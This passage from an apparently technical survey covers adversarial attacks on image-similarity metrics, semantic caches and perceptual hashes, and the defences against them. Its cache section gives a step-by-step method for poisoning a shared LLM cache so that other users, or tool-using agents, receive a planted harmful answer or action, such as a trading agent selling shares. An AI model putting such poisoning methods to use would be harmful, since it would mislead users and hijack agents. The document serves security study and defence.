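- **FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the same amount in the harmful direction. The program increases this amount until the choice reverses or the change reaches about 6 grey levels.
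- **PGD** takes up to 30 small steps and can change a value by at most about 4 grey levels.
- **The one-pixel attack** changes a single pixel. It finds a suitable position and colour by trial and error, and needs only the metric's scores.
- **Spatial warping** (stAdv) moves pixels instead of changing their colours. An extra term in its loss penalises neighbouring pixels for moving by different amounts, which keeps the distortion smooth.

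The table shows how often the first three methods reversed the choice, counting only triplets on which the metric originally agreed with people. WaDIQaM-FR is another learned metric. FGSM had a looser limit than PGD, so its rates can be higher even though it is the weaker method.

| Metric | Agreed with people before the attack | Reversed by FGSM | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
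| L2 | 79.7% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83.3% | 87% | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 27% | 21% | 67% |

No metric withstood all three methods. DISTS did best against the gradient attacks, but changing one pixel still reversed two thirds of its choices. The patches were only 64 by 64 pixels, so one pixel matters more than it would in a full-size photograph.

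L2 is a useful baseline because, by the triangle inequality, changing every value by at most 4 grey levels can't change an image's root-mean-square distance from the reference by more than 4 grey levels. The attack could therefore reverse L2's ranking of the two images only when they were already almost equally far from the reference. LPIPS has no comparable limit, and successful PGD attacks on it changed the image by only 1.0 to 1.3 grey levels on average.

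These attacks altered the better image so that the metric rated it lower. Ghildyal and Liu also used PGD to alter the worse image, bringing it closer to the reference. This reversed 60% of the AlexNet version's rankings, compared with 78% when they pushed the better image away.

### Larger images and closer pairs

Whether an attack reverses the metric's ranking of two images also depends on how far apart their scores were originally. For the AlexNet version of LPIPS, the average gap between the two distances was 0.024 when the original ranking differed from people's and 0.169 when it matched. PGD reversed 99% of the rankings that differed, which made them match people's preferences.

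Ghildyal and Liu repeated the PGD attack on two other datasets, PieAPP and CLIC. From PieAPP they used only triplets on which more than 85% of people chose the same image. CLIC comes from an image compression contest, and its pairs seem to be closer. The table again counts only triplets on which the metric agreed with people before the attack.

| Images | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS (AlexNet) | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
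| Original test, 64 × 64 pixels | 24.1% | 53.6% | 77.9% | 20.7% |
| PieAPP, 256 × 256 | 6.1% | 36.8% | 73.3% | 3.7% |
| CLIC, 256 × 256 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| CLIC, 768 × 768 | 80.2% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 32.5% |

At the same image size, PGD reversed 4% of DISTS's choices on one collection and 87% on the other. A single reversal rate is therefore hard to interpret without other metrics' rates on the same images. DISTS had the lowest rate in every row and LPIPS had the highest or tied for it, so their order is more reliable than any of the percentages.

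### Transfer between metrics

An attacker may not know which metric a system uses. To test whether an attack on one metric also works on others, Ghildyal and Liu first warped images to attack the AlexNet version of LPIPS. The attack reversed 41% of the metric's correct choices. They then took the 2,726 images whose changes they considered strictly imperceptible and tested them on 18 other metrics, again counting only triplets on which each metric had originally agreed with people.

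Warping alone transferred poorly to most metrics. It reversed 4% of choices for SSIM and 6% for both DISTS and the VGG version of LPIPS. Adding 20 steps of PGD to the warped images raised the rates to 26% for SSIM, 33% for DISTS and 43% for LPIPS. SSIM is a fixed formula with no training data, so an attack can transfer even when the target metric hasn't learned the same patterns as the metric the attack was designed against.

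Some of this transfer probably occurred simply because many of the selected pairs were close on other metrics too. The selected images were those on which a tiny change had been enough to reverse LPIPS's ranking, and in a close pair almost any damage to the better image could reverse the ranking. The combined attack reversed 12% of L2's rankings, although it was not designed to target L2. On the more clear-cut PieAPP triplets, images made with PGD on LPIPS reversed only 3.7% of SSIM's rankings, 4.0% of DISTS's and 11.4% of those of the VGG version of LPIPS.

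Resisting transferred images is weak evidence that a metric is robust. The combined attack reversed only 11% of WaDIQaM-FR's choices, one of the lowest rates of any metric, but PGD with access to WaDIQaM-FR's own gradients reversed nearly all of them.

### Why agreement with people does not predict resistance

Tests against human judgements use images produced without reference to the metric, while an attacker searches for the change that affects the metric most. A 64 × 64 pixel colour patch contains 12,288 numbers, and the distortions used to train and test LPIPS cover a tiny part of the possible changes to them.

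Because LPIPS curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, a tiny change in the most sensitive direction adds thousands of times as much distance as random noise of the same size does on average. A metric could therefore match people's reactions to noise perfectly and still assign far too much distance to an optimised change.

In the VGG version of LPIPS, Zhang, Isola and colleagues used human judgements of image similarity to set only 1,472 channel weights. These weights can reduce the influence of a channel that responds too strongly, but they can't change what any channel responds to. The metric therefore keeps features that a network learned for classifying photographs. Small optimised changes to an image can disturb those features, and fitting only the weights makes it harder for human judgements to correct the problem.

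Metrics with similar accuracy can differ widely in their resistance to attack. E-LPIPS agreed with people 69.2% of the time, compared with 68.7% and 70.1% for two ordinary versions of LPIPS, but the first attack by Kettunen and colleagues could move an image only about a fifth as far from its source with E-LPIPS as with the ordinary versions. In Ghildyal and Liu's tests, DISTS and the AlexNet version of LPIPS had almost the same accuracy, but PGD reversed 21% of DISTS's choices and 78% of LPIPS's.

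A metric that is robust to an ordinary change may still be vulnerable to an optimised version of it. Earlier researchers found that a metric called PIM was robust to small shifts of the image. But in the transfer test, warps optimised against LPIPS reversed 31% of the choices made by one version of PIM, the highest rate among the learned metrics.

### Newer quality metrics

LPIPS and DISTS are full-reference metrics, which compare a distorted image with its original. No-reference metrics rate an image on its own, and researchers have developed several attacks specifically for them. According to *Robustness as Architecture* (2025), one early method used a single noise pattern to raise the quality score of any image, and its successor, FACPA, produces a separate pattern for each image.

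More recent full-reference metrics are more accurate than LPIPS but still easy to attack. *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) compares LPIPS with two newer metrics, TOPIQ (2024) and the paper's own BiRQA. TOPIQ uses attention to combine features at several scales. BiRQA gives a small network four simpler maps of the image, which measure structure, local detail, colour differences and fine texture.

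The next table shows how often each metric made the correct choice on the data collected for LPIPS, with pixel changes limited to 8/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack use gradients, while Square Attack uses only the metric's scores. The accuracies without an attack are higher than those originally reported for LPIPS, so the table's figures are best compared only with one another.

| Metric | No attack | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
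|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 74.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 51.1% |
| TOPIQ | 78.4% | 32.0% | 34.1% | 54.2% |
| BiRQA | 79.4% | 35.0% | 37.6% | 57.1% |
| LPIPS, adversarially trained | 73.6% | 48.6% | 45.9% | 64.3% |
| TOPIQ, adversarially trained | 77.5% | 54.4% | 55.2% | 65.8% |
| BiRQA, adversarially trained | 78.2% | 56.1% | 58.0% | 69.0% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Without adversarial training, all three metrics did worse than guessing against both gradient attacks, and not much better than guessing against an attacker who saw only scores. Adversarial training helped considerably and lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about one point, but even the best metric did only slightly better than guessing against gradient attacks.

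The choice of attack also affects how robust a metric appears. The untrained BiRQA scored 52.1% against FACPA but only 35.0% against the Carlini–Wagner attack, so a developer who tested only with FACPA would have underestimated the danger. An attacker can also try several methods on each image and keep the best result, so a metric's accuracy in practice could be lower than the figure in any column.

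The bottom three rows use what Gushchin and colleagues call anchored adversarial training. It leaves half the images in each training batch unattacked to serve as anchors. The loss penalises the model if an attacked image's predicted quality rises above that of the next better anchor or falls below that of the next worse one. Gushchin and colleagues also prove a limit on the prediction error, but it applies to a batch on which this loss is already small, so it doesn't guarantee anything about new images.

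The Carlini–Wagner attack shrinks the advantage of the newer metrics, TOPIQ and BiRQA, over LPIPS on KADID-10k, a collection of 10,125 distorted images with human quality ratings. Without an attack, the rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.893 for LPIPS, 0.938 for TOPIQ and 0.954 for BiRQA. Under the attack, it fell to 0.260, 0.284 and 0.295, respectively. Adversarial training raised BiRQA's correlation under the attack to 0.610.

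## Systems that act when similarity crosses a threshold

Some systems act on a similarity score without anyone looking at the two inputs. Two examples are semantic caches, which reuse a language model's answers, and perceptual hashes, which help platforms recognise copies of known images. A collision in either system can harm someone who did nothing unusual.

### How one user can plant another user's answer

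A semantic cache saves time and money by reusing a language model's answers. When a new question's cosine similarity to a stored question reaches a threshold, often 0.8, the cache returns the stored answer without running the model. Otherwise the model answers, and the service stores that answer under the new question's embedding. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba offer such caches. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, point out that the savings depend on sharing a cache between users, because one person rarely asks similar questions repeatedly.

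Sharing lets an attacker with an ordinary account plant an answer:

1. The attacker picks a question that other people are likely to ask.
2. The attacker writes a request that leads the model to give a harmful answer, and adds text that moves the request's embedding close to that of the chosen question.
3. The service finds no match, runs the model and stores the harmful answer under that embedding.
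4. Another user asks the chosen question, and the service returns the stored answer.

The attacker never edits the cache directly. The cache sends its stored answer straight to the user, whereas text retrieved from a poisoned search collection first passes through a language model, which generates the answer.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this attack on 50 ordinary questions, using malicious instructions drawn from a set of 4,185. At a threshold of 0.8, the user's question matched the planted entry 86.9% of the time in a cache of answers and 85.8% in a cache of the model's intermediate calculations. The user received a malicious response slightly less often (81.1% and 83.0%), because the model had refused some of the attacker's requests. The match rate was 80.6% on Amazon's commercial service and 88.3% on Microsoft's.

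They also attacked agents, programs in which a language model chooses and runs software tools. Some agents cache these choices. The entry planted in the cache, a command to read a system file, matched 90.6% of users' requests. The agent's rate of choosing the right tool fell from 93.2% to 8.7%, about what we would expect if every match led to the wrong tool. In a demonstration with a trading agent, a harmless question about market news triggered an order to sell 5,000 shares.

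The attacker doesn't need the cache's own encoder. When attacker and cache used the same small public encoder, the match rate was between 92.1% and 94.0%. The table shows the rates when they used different encoders.

| Pair of encoders | Attacker uses the first, cache the second | Attacker uses the second, cache the first |
|---|---|---|
| BGE and E5 | 86.9% | 81.7% |
| GTE and MiniLM | 80.1% | 78.6% |
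| E5 and GTE | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| BGE and GTE | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| E5 and MiniLM | 55.9% | 54.2% |
| BGE and MiniLM | 50.7% | 49.8% |

The main test used BGE to attack a cache built on E5, and this pair of encoders had the best transfer. With a less closely related encoder, the attacker would have succeeded only about half the time.

In *LaCache*, another group (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the attack's basic result with access to the cache's encoder. When the model had given the answer the attacker wanted, the planted entry matched about 80% of the time.

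Wu and colleagues used a simpler method that keeps the target question in the request and adds an instruction or false background information. It succeeded 82% of the time on Amazon's service, 89% on Microsoft's and 87% on Alibaba's. In a test on 20 questions, the planted answers were also returned for 95.7% of paraphrases. That rate fell to 70.0% when the attacker used the encoder's weights to optimise the request, probably because the optimisation fitted the request too closely to one wording.

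These figures don't show how many users an attack would reach in practice. The cache returns the closest entry, which may come from an ordinary user's similarly worded question instead of the attacker's. Entries also expire, by default after 10 seconds on Alibaba's service, so an attacker would have to keep planting them.

### What a stricter threshold costs

Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that the attack's success declined gradually as the threshold rose from 0.75 to 0.90. In tests by Wu and colleagues, success held steady until the threshold passed 0.95, then dropped sharply.

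Such a strict threshold also rejects many useful matches. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) replayed 60,000 chatbot prompts and 150,000 search queries with no attacker present. The last column of the table shows the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers that came from the cache.

| Traffic and threshold | Requests answered from cache | Wrong answers, as a share of all requests | Wrong answers, as a share of cached answers |
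|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Chatbot, 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.16% | 7.1% |
| Chatbot, 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.68% | 7.4% |
| Search, 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40.1% |
| Search, 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.66% | 16.6% |
| Search, 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.37% | 12.6% |

On the chatbot prompts, raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the use of the cache without making its answers more reliable. A question about pausing a subscription can be very similar to one about cancelling it, yet the two need different answers. The true error rates are probably lower than these, because a human check found the datasets' labels unreliable at high similarity.

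A stricter threshold works better against some attacks than others. In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) raised the threshold until it rejected 5% of valid matches. This blocked 95.5% of the collisions that used optimised strings, but only 24.0% of the fluent requests that reworded the target question and steered the model towards a wrong answer. The fluent requests really are similar to the target question, and only the added instruction makes the stored answer wrong.

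### Locality and collision resistance

Designers of secure hash functions aim for an avalanche effect, in which any small change to the input scrambles the output. Under a strict version, flipping one input bit changes each output bit with probability one half, so about 128 bits of a 256-bit hash change. An attacker therefore can't tell whether an attempt came close to a collision, and can't gradually refine it into one.

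A cache with such keys would recognise only exact repeats, so a semantic cache needs keys with the opposite property, locality. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that performance and collision resistance conflict, and that semantic caches are inherently vulnerable.

The conflict with the avalanche effect doesn't prove that every possible semantic key is vulnerable. Suppose a program could rewrite every question into one standard wording for its meaning and then apply a secure hash. All paraphrases would share a key, and finding two questions with different meanings and the same key would be as hard as breaking the hash. Nobody knows how to build a program that does this reliably. Existing caches are vulnerable because their encoders capture meaning imperfectly and because similarity rises gradually as an attacker gets closer to the target.

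### A lower bound on wrong matches

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove a lemma about how often a permissive cache must be wrong. Let h be the hit rate, the probability that the cache returns a stored answer. Let c be the probability that the closest stored answer would be right, whether or not the cache returns it. A right hit requires a right answer to be available, so

Pr[hit and right] ≤ c

All other hits are wrong:

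Pr[hit and wrong] = h − Pr[hit and right] ≥ h − c

Dividing by h gives the share of hits that are wrong:

Pr[wrong | hit] ≥ 1 − c/h

For example, suppose 1,000 questions arrive and the closest stored answer would be right for 600 of them. If the cache answers 800, at least 200 of its answers (25%) are wrong. If a stricter threshold makes it answer only 500, the bound becomes 1 − 600/500 = −20%, which is uninformative because all 500 answers could be right.

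The bound can be loose, as the search queries replayed by Xin and Abouelseoud show. At a threshold of 0.80, the cache answered 85.6% of requests and was right on 51.3% of all requests. The other 14.4% were not answered from the cache, so c must lie between 51.3% and 65.7%. The lemma guarantees that at least 23% of the hits were wrong, while the measured share was 40%. At 0.99, c is the same because the closest stored questions haven't changed, but the hit rate is only 10.9%, so the bound is negative even though 12.6% of the hits were wrong.

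The lemma measures how permissive a cache is and involves no attacker. It would hold even for a cache that decided when to return an answer by secret coin tosses, which an attacker could not influence. Conversely, a cache with a hit rate below c could still match an unusual string that an attacker knows how to find. The evidence that attackers can find collisions comes from the experiments.

### How a neural network produces an image hash

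A perceptual hash is a short code that should stay the same, or nearly so, when someone resizes or compresses an image. Apple's NeuralHash, as Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe it, works in three steps:

1. A neural network turns the resized image into an embedding z of 128 numbers. Apple trained it with a contrastive loss.
2. The program computes the inner product of z with each of 96 fixed vectors r₁, …, r₉₆. Each of these defines a hyperplane through the origin.
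3. It records a 1 for each positive result and a 0 for each negative one, so each bit shows which side of a hyperplane the embedding is on.

With three hyperplane vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −2), the embedding (3, 1) gives the products 3, 1 and 1, so its hash is 111. The embedding (3, 2) gives 3, 2 and −1, so its hash is 110. But (30, 10) has the same hash as (3, 1), because multiplying an embedding by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any product.

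If the hyperplanes have random directions, two embeddings at an angle of θ degrees differ in any given bit with probability θ/180. All 96 bits agree about 59% of the time at an angle of 1°, about 0.4% of the time at 10°, and with probability 2^−96 at 90°. Accidental matches should therefore be extremely rare if the embeddings of unrelated images point in very different directions.

### The NeuralHash collisions

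In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to compare photos that people upload to iCloud with hashes of known child sexual abuse images. According to a Motherboard report quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), a GitHub user published what they said was an implementation of NeuralHash, Apple's hashing algorithm, on 18 August, and within hours someone else claimed to have produced two different images with the same hash. Apple replied that this was not the final version. Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) criticised the company for considering the cryptography but not how attackers would treat the whole system. Roboflow, a computer-vision company, found two pairs of different images "in the wild" with identical hashes.

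Struppek and colleagues then tested deliberate collisions. They extracted the network from a Mac and used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for the real database. For each of 10,000 other photographs, they chose the closest of these hashes and tried to adjust the photograph so that all 96 bits matched. They succeeded with 90.81% of the photographs. Most of the changes were hard to notice, though some left conspicuous patches of colour.

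Choosing the closest of 20,580 targets is easier than matching one specific image, but an attacker who wants to frame someone only needs to match any one entry. The attacker would also need hashes from the real database, which Apple planned to store on devices only in encrypted form. Struppek and colleagues warn that images made to match could incriminate innocent people or flood the system with false alarms. They also found that altering an image that should match could prevent the match.

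### Ordinary photographs and later versions

Apple withdrew the plan, but NeuralHash remains on its devices. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) looked for collisions between photographs that nobody had altered to collide. If all 96 bits of a hash were independent and evenly split between 0 and 1, finding a collision would take about 2^48 (280 trillion) images. This is far fewer than the 2^96 possible hashes because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images.

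Among 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, NeuralHash produced 12 collisions between different-looking images, the first after about 70,000 photographs. An ideal 31-bit hash would produce about as many, though NeuralHash's hashes have 96 bits. Faces share many features, so their hashes share many bits. For 30 of the 96 bits, more than 65% of the face photographs had the same value. An equally large set of photographs without people produced no such collisions.

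Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe the collisions they found as the first exact natural ones in NeuralHash, though Roboflow's two pairs appear to be earlier examples. They also estimated how often collisions occur, which is their larger contribution. An updated version of NeuralHash, apparently in use since early 2024, had similar rates of false matches. Apple reproduced the results and said it was investigating solutions.

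Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also found false matches in Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which uses hand-designed image features instead of a neural network. Its hashes are 1,152 bits long, and two hashes match when the distance between them is below a threshold. Microsoft does not publish that threshold, so they tested two values from earlier research. On the celebrity photographs, the looser threshold gave 32 false matches and the stricter one gave 1. Even at the stricter threshold, PhotoDNA was only about as good at avoiding false matches as an ideal 34-bit hash, so making a hash longer does not help much if the extra bits repeat the same information. Celebrity portraits are a narrow sample, however, and nobody has published false-match rates for the images these systems are meant to detect.

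### Control, cost and second checks

In a semantic cache, the attacker writes the stored entry and the victim supplies the new query. The attacker must guess what the victim will ask, and the planted entry has to match several possible wordings. In image matching, whoever runs the database controls the stored hashes, and the attacker supplies the new image by getting it onto the victim's device. An attacker with the hash code can confirm the match before sending anything. Struppek and colleagues add that a government or company that controls the database could include legal images to find the people who share them.

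A false match in a cache may result in nothing worse than a poor answer, but it can also give someone dangerous medical advice or make an agent act without permission. A false match in image scanning can expose private photographs to a reviewer, lock someone out of an account or lead to a criminal accusation.

Image scanning usually includes a second check. Apple's engineers said that an account would need about 30 matches before anyone reviewed its images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimated that about one in 1,700 face photographs would match some entry in a database of a million similar hashes. Someone with 10,000 such photographs would therefore have about six false matches on average. If these were independent, the chance of reaching 30 would be less than one in a trillion. But an album can contain many near-identical photographs of one person, and an attacker can send 30 altered images.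 Human reviewers could still recognise the error, but their review would intrude somewhat on the owner's privacy.

Caches often return an answer without a second check, partly because checking uses some of the time and money the cache is meant to save. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) warns that asking a language model to approve matches before the user gets a reply would add a model call to many requests. In tests by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, this kind of check blocked 69.5% to 100% of poisoned entries, depending on the attack, but took 4.4 seconds per match.

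Smaller models are faster but less reliable. Xin and Abouelseoud used one to check whether a stored answer suited a new question, which took about 33 milliseconds. At the same error rate, the model let the cache answer up to 3.1 percentage points more of the chatbot prompts than a threshold alone, but it usually did worse than the threshold on search queries. Training it on examples from each dataset produced gains on both. These tests measured ordinary errors and did not include attacks.

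Liang and colleagues add a check on the answer. When two questions match, a model generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, and the cache compares their embedding with that of the stored answer's opening. This reduced the match rate of key-collision attacks from 80% to zero, while 93% of ordinary paraphrases still matched. The check also tests whether two embeddings are close, but the attacker can influence the stored answer only through the language model. Attacks that prompted the model to give the correct answer first and the harmful content afterwards still succeeded 17% of the time. Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that the method blocked only 39.3% of their fluent attacks, because a wrong answer can have nearly the same wording as the right one.

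Their own check deletes parts of the stored question and tests whether the remainder is more similar to the new question. A large increase in similarity suggests that the stored question is a copy of the new one with an added instruction. The cache rejects the match if the deleted text also seems to have influenced the stored answer. This blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of poisoned entries, depending on the attack, and added about 0.02 milliseconds per match. The cache computes the embeddings of the shortened questions in advance, so the check needs no model call while a user is waiting.

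Giving each user a separate cache would prevent one user from planting an answer for another, but would lose the savings from sharing.

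## Defences and what each one guarantees

Engineers can defend a similarity system by altering inputs before encoding them, retraining the encoder, mathematically limiting how far an embedding can move, or adding a second test. Only the mathematical limit comes with a proof. The other defences are supported only by tests against particular attacks, so it matters whether the attacker knew about the defence. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with this knowledge, often succeed where the original attack fails.

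### Averaging over random transformations

E-LPIPS, the hardened version of LPIPS, keeps the trained weights of the underlying image classifier fixed. It applies the same random transformation T to both images, measures their LPIPS distance, and averages the result over many transformations:

d_E(x, y) = E[ d(T(x), T(y)) ]

Each E-LPIPS transformation shifts both images by up to seven pixels, shuffles their colour channels and darkens each channel by a random amount. It may also mirror or shrink them. An attacker therefore needs a change that works under most of these transformations. Because both images go through the same transformation, E-LPIPS doesn't treat a photograph and its mirror image as identical.

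Kettunen and colleagues also made the metric compare more layers, including the raw pixels, and randomly switched off 1% of the network's units in each evaluation (dropout). They replaced max pooling with averaging. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each small region, so an attacker can alter the smaller values without affecting later layers.

The table shows how each addition performed against the attack that changes an image's appearance while keeping its distance from the source nearly constant. Each figure is how far the attack moved the image, relative to a slightly noisy copy, averaged over 30 images.

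| Version of the metric | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| LPIPS (VGG) | 16.3 |
| With all layers and average pooling | 14.5 |
| With shifts, flips and swapped axes as well | 10.8 |
| With colour changes as well | 6.3 |
| With shrinking as well | 4.6 |
| With dropout as well (full E-LPIPS) | 3.0 |

This attack was adaptive, computing gradients through the random transformations. That technique had already broken similar defences for classifiers, so Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, doubted that averaging would protect a metric. Kettunen and colleagues argue that metrics are different because an attacker has to change features throughout the network, while a classifier attack only has to change the final output. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the designers' own attacks on a small set of images, and those attacks still caused some errors of both kinds.

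A single E-LPIPS evaluation takes about 10% longer than an LPIPS evaluation but gives only a noisy estimate. Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging at least 300 evaluations for a precise distance. With 300 evaluations, a comparison takes about 330 times as long as with LPIPS. A search system could save time by storing features for a fixed set of transformations, but fixing them makes the metric less robust.

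### JPEG compression and consistency checks

JPEG compression describes an image as a sum of wave patterns and stores the finest ones less precisely, because people hardly notice them. This can destroy the small changes an attacker has optimised. Zhang, Jha and colleagues tested JPEG as a defence against adversarial illusions, the slightly altered images whose embeddings match those of unrelated text. They then designed new illusions to survive compression. JPEG's rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation during the search.

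| Image given to ImageBind | Mean cosine with the target | Received the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary illusion | 0.77 | 100% |
| Ordinary illusion after compression | 0.17 | 5% |
| JPEG-resistant illusion | 0.36 | 72% |
| JPEG-resistant illusion after compression | 0.40 | 88% |

On AudioCLIP, compression cut the success rate from 100% to 27%, and the adaptive attack raised it back to 94%. Compression made the attack harder, since the cosine with the target fell from 0.77 to 0.40. But genuine pairs of images and captions in ImageBind have an average cosine of only about 0.29, so the weakened illusions were still close enough to their targets.

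A system can also test whether an image's embedding is stable. It transforms the image in several ways, such as mirroring, blurring or compressing it, and compares the resulting embeddings with the original's. In ImageBind, the mean cosine similarity was 0.88 for unaltered photographs and 0.37 for ordinary illusions. The JPEG-resistant illusions averaged 0.78, even though Zhang, Jha and colleagues had not optimised them against this test. By a rough calculation from the reported spread, a cut-off that caught half of these illusions would also reject about 7% of unaltered photographs.

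Both defences work only if the attacker's changes are fragile. They do little about images that an encoder confuses without any attack, because those images contain no fragile pattern to remove or detect.

### Redrawing the image with a generative model

Purification uses a generative model to redraw an image before encoding it. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a code, adds random noise to the code and reconstructs the image. The VAE learned from natural images, so its reconstructions keep the main content but tend to lose small optimised patterns. Akbarian and colleagues took the most common prediction across ten reconstructions of each image.

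One test of purification used published illusions for ImageBind and a program that generates new images from the embeddings. Without the defence, 62% of the generated images received the attacker's label and none received the original label. With it, none received the attacker's label and 43% received the original one, compared with 42% for unaltered photographs without the defence. A single reconstruction recovered the original label in only 22% of cases, so voting across several reconstructions contributed about half of the gain.

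These results don't show that purification is more secure than compression. In the same test, JPEG compression, blurring and random geometric changes also reduced the attacker's success to 0% or 1%. The attacker had not designed the illusions to survive any of these defences, and JPEG failed once an attacker took it into account.

Akbarian and colleagues tried one adaptive attack, although elsewhere in the paper they assume an attacker who cannot optimise through the purifier. The attacker had the VAE and computed gradients through it for up to 3,000 steps. No image reached the required cosine of 0.8 with the target, and most stayed below 0.19. With no VAE in place, the attack generally reached 0.8 within 1,000 steps. The 0.8 requirement was strict, but most images also stayed far below 0.52, the mean cosine at which undefended attacks had first succeeded.

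Akbarian and colleagues attribute the attack's failure to the VAE disrupting the gradients. If so, collisions may still exist that the attack failed to find. JPEG's rounding also disrupts gradients, and a smooth approximation overcame that problem. A stronger test would average the gradient over many random reconstructions, try a search that needs no gradients, and check that the attack succeeds when allowed larger changes. Akbarian and colleagues report none of these tests, so their result is only weak evidence that purification can withstand an informed attacker.

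The supplement to *Breaking the Illusion* estimates that the VAE adds 2.3% to the computation for one image, while a diffusion model, which removes noise in repeated steps, adds 21.8%. These figures appear to leave out the extra computation for voting, which requires running the encoder and the program that uses its embeddings once for each reconstruction.

Purification also changes the embeddings of unaltered images, which then have a mean cosine similarity of 0.93 to the original embeddings. A copy-detection system with a threshold of 0.95 would therefore miss many real copies unless it also purified its reference images.

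### Adversarial training of LPIPS

Adversarial training changes the metric itself. To make R-LPIPS, Ghazanfari and colleagues trained LPIPS on human choices in the usual way, but at each step they altered one of the two distorted images to make the metric's error as large as possible:

min over θ, w of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss( G(d(x, x₀ + δ), d(x, x₁)), h )

Here x is the original image, x₀ and x₁ are its distorted versions, and G and h have the same meaning as in ordinary LPIPS training. The training adjusts the channel weights w and the parameters θ of G. As written, this procedure doesn't change the features that the metric compares, which may explain why it helped so little.

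An attack on one image with a pixel limit of 8/255 lowered LPIPS's agreement with people from 69.8% to 59.9%, and R-LPIPS's from 69.2% to 62.4%, averaged over six kinds of distortion. When Croce and colleagues attacked R-LPIPS on the same dataset with half that limit, its agreement fell to 7.0%. Their attack altered the reference image, which affects both distances, and used 100 steps of a stronger version of PGD.

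Ghazanfari and colleagues also searched for false mismatches, changing photographs by up to 5% of the pixel range. Nearly all LPIPS distances rose above 0.5, a level at which earlier research suggested that people notice a difference. The R-LPIPS distances stayed well below 0.5, even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS. But that level was set for ordinary LPIPS, and a metric with smaller weights would give smaller distances for every pair of images, so the comparison may make R-LPIPS look more robust than it is.

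Gushchin and colleagues compared several ways of training LPIPS adversarially. The table shows each version's rank correlation with people's quality ratings on KADID-10k, with a pixel limit of 8/255.

| Training | No attack | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LPIPS | 0.893 | 0.260 | 0.239 | 46 minutes |
| R-LPIPS | 0.858 | 0.327 | 0.266 | 123 minutes |
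| Adversarial training with adjusted quality labels | 0.852 | 0.523 | 0.481 | 101 minutes |
| Anchored adversarial training | 0.860 | 0.578 | 0.532 | 339 minutes |

The better methods account for the slight change an attack can make to an image's true quality. Adjusting the labels does this directly, while anchored training only requires attacked images to stay ranked between unattacked ones. R-LPIPS's poor results therefore reflect its training method more than adversarial training in general.

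### Keeping CLIP's embeddings in place

Croce and colleagues achieved much larger gains by retraining the whole image encoder. Their main method, FARE, starts with two copies of CLIP's image encoder. It freezes one copy, φ₀, and trains the other, φ, to make this loss small:

L(x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

The notation ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. For each training image, PGD searches for the small change that moves the new encoder's embedding farthest from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. Training then adjusts φ to move that embedding back toward the original one. FARE needs no labels or captions, and because the new embeddings stay near the old ones, CLIP's text encoder still works with them.

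The triangle inequality shows how this limits bounded collisions. Suppose that for two images x and t, the new encoder's embeddings never lie more than η from the original clean embeddings under any allowed change. If the original embeddings are D apart, then

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(t)‖ ≥ D − 2η

With D = 1.2 and η = 0.1, no allowed change to x can bring its embedding closer than 1.0 to t's. This isn't a certificate, because PGD may miss the worst change and a small loss on training images doesn't ensure a small η on new ones.

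FARE protects against small changes to an image, but its objective does not correct CLIP's existing false matches. If the original CLIP gives two different-looking photographs nearly the same embedding, the loss trains the new encoder to do so too.

Croce and colleagues tested the encoders on NIGHTS, the collection of synthetic images used to develop DreamSim, and on BAPPS, the collection of small distorted patches used to develop LPIPS. An attacker could change each pixel value of the reference image by up to 4/255. The table shows how often each metric made the same choice as people.

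| Metric | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| Ordinary CLIP (ConvNeXt) | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| CLIP with FARE, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

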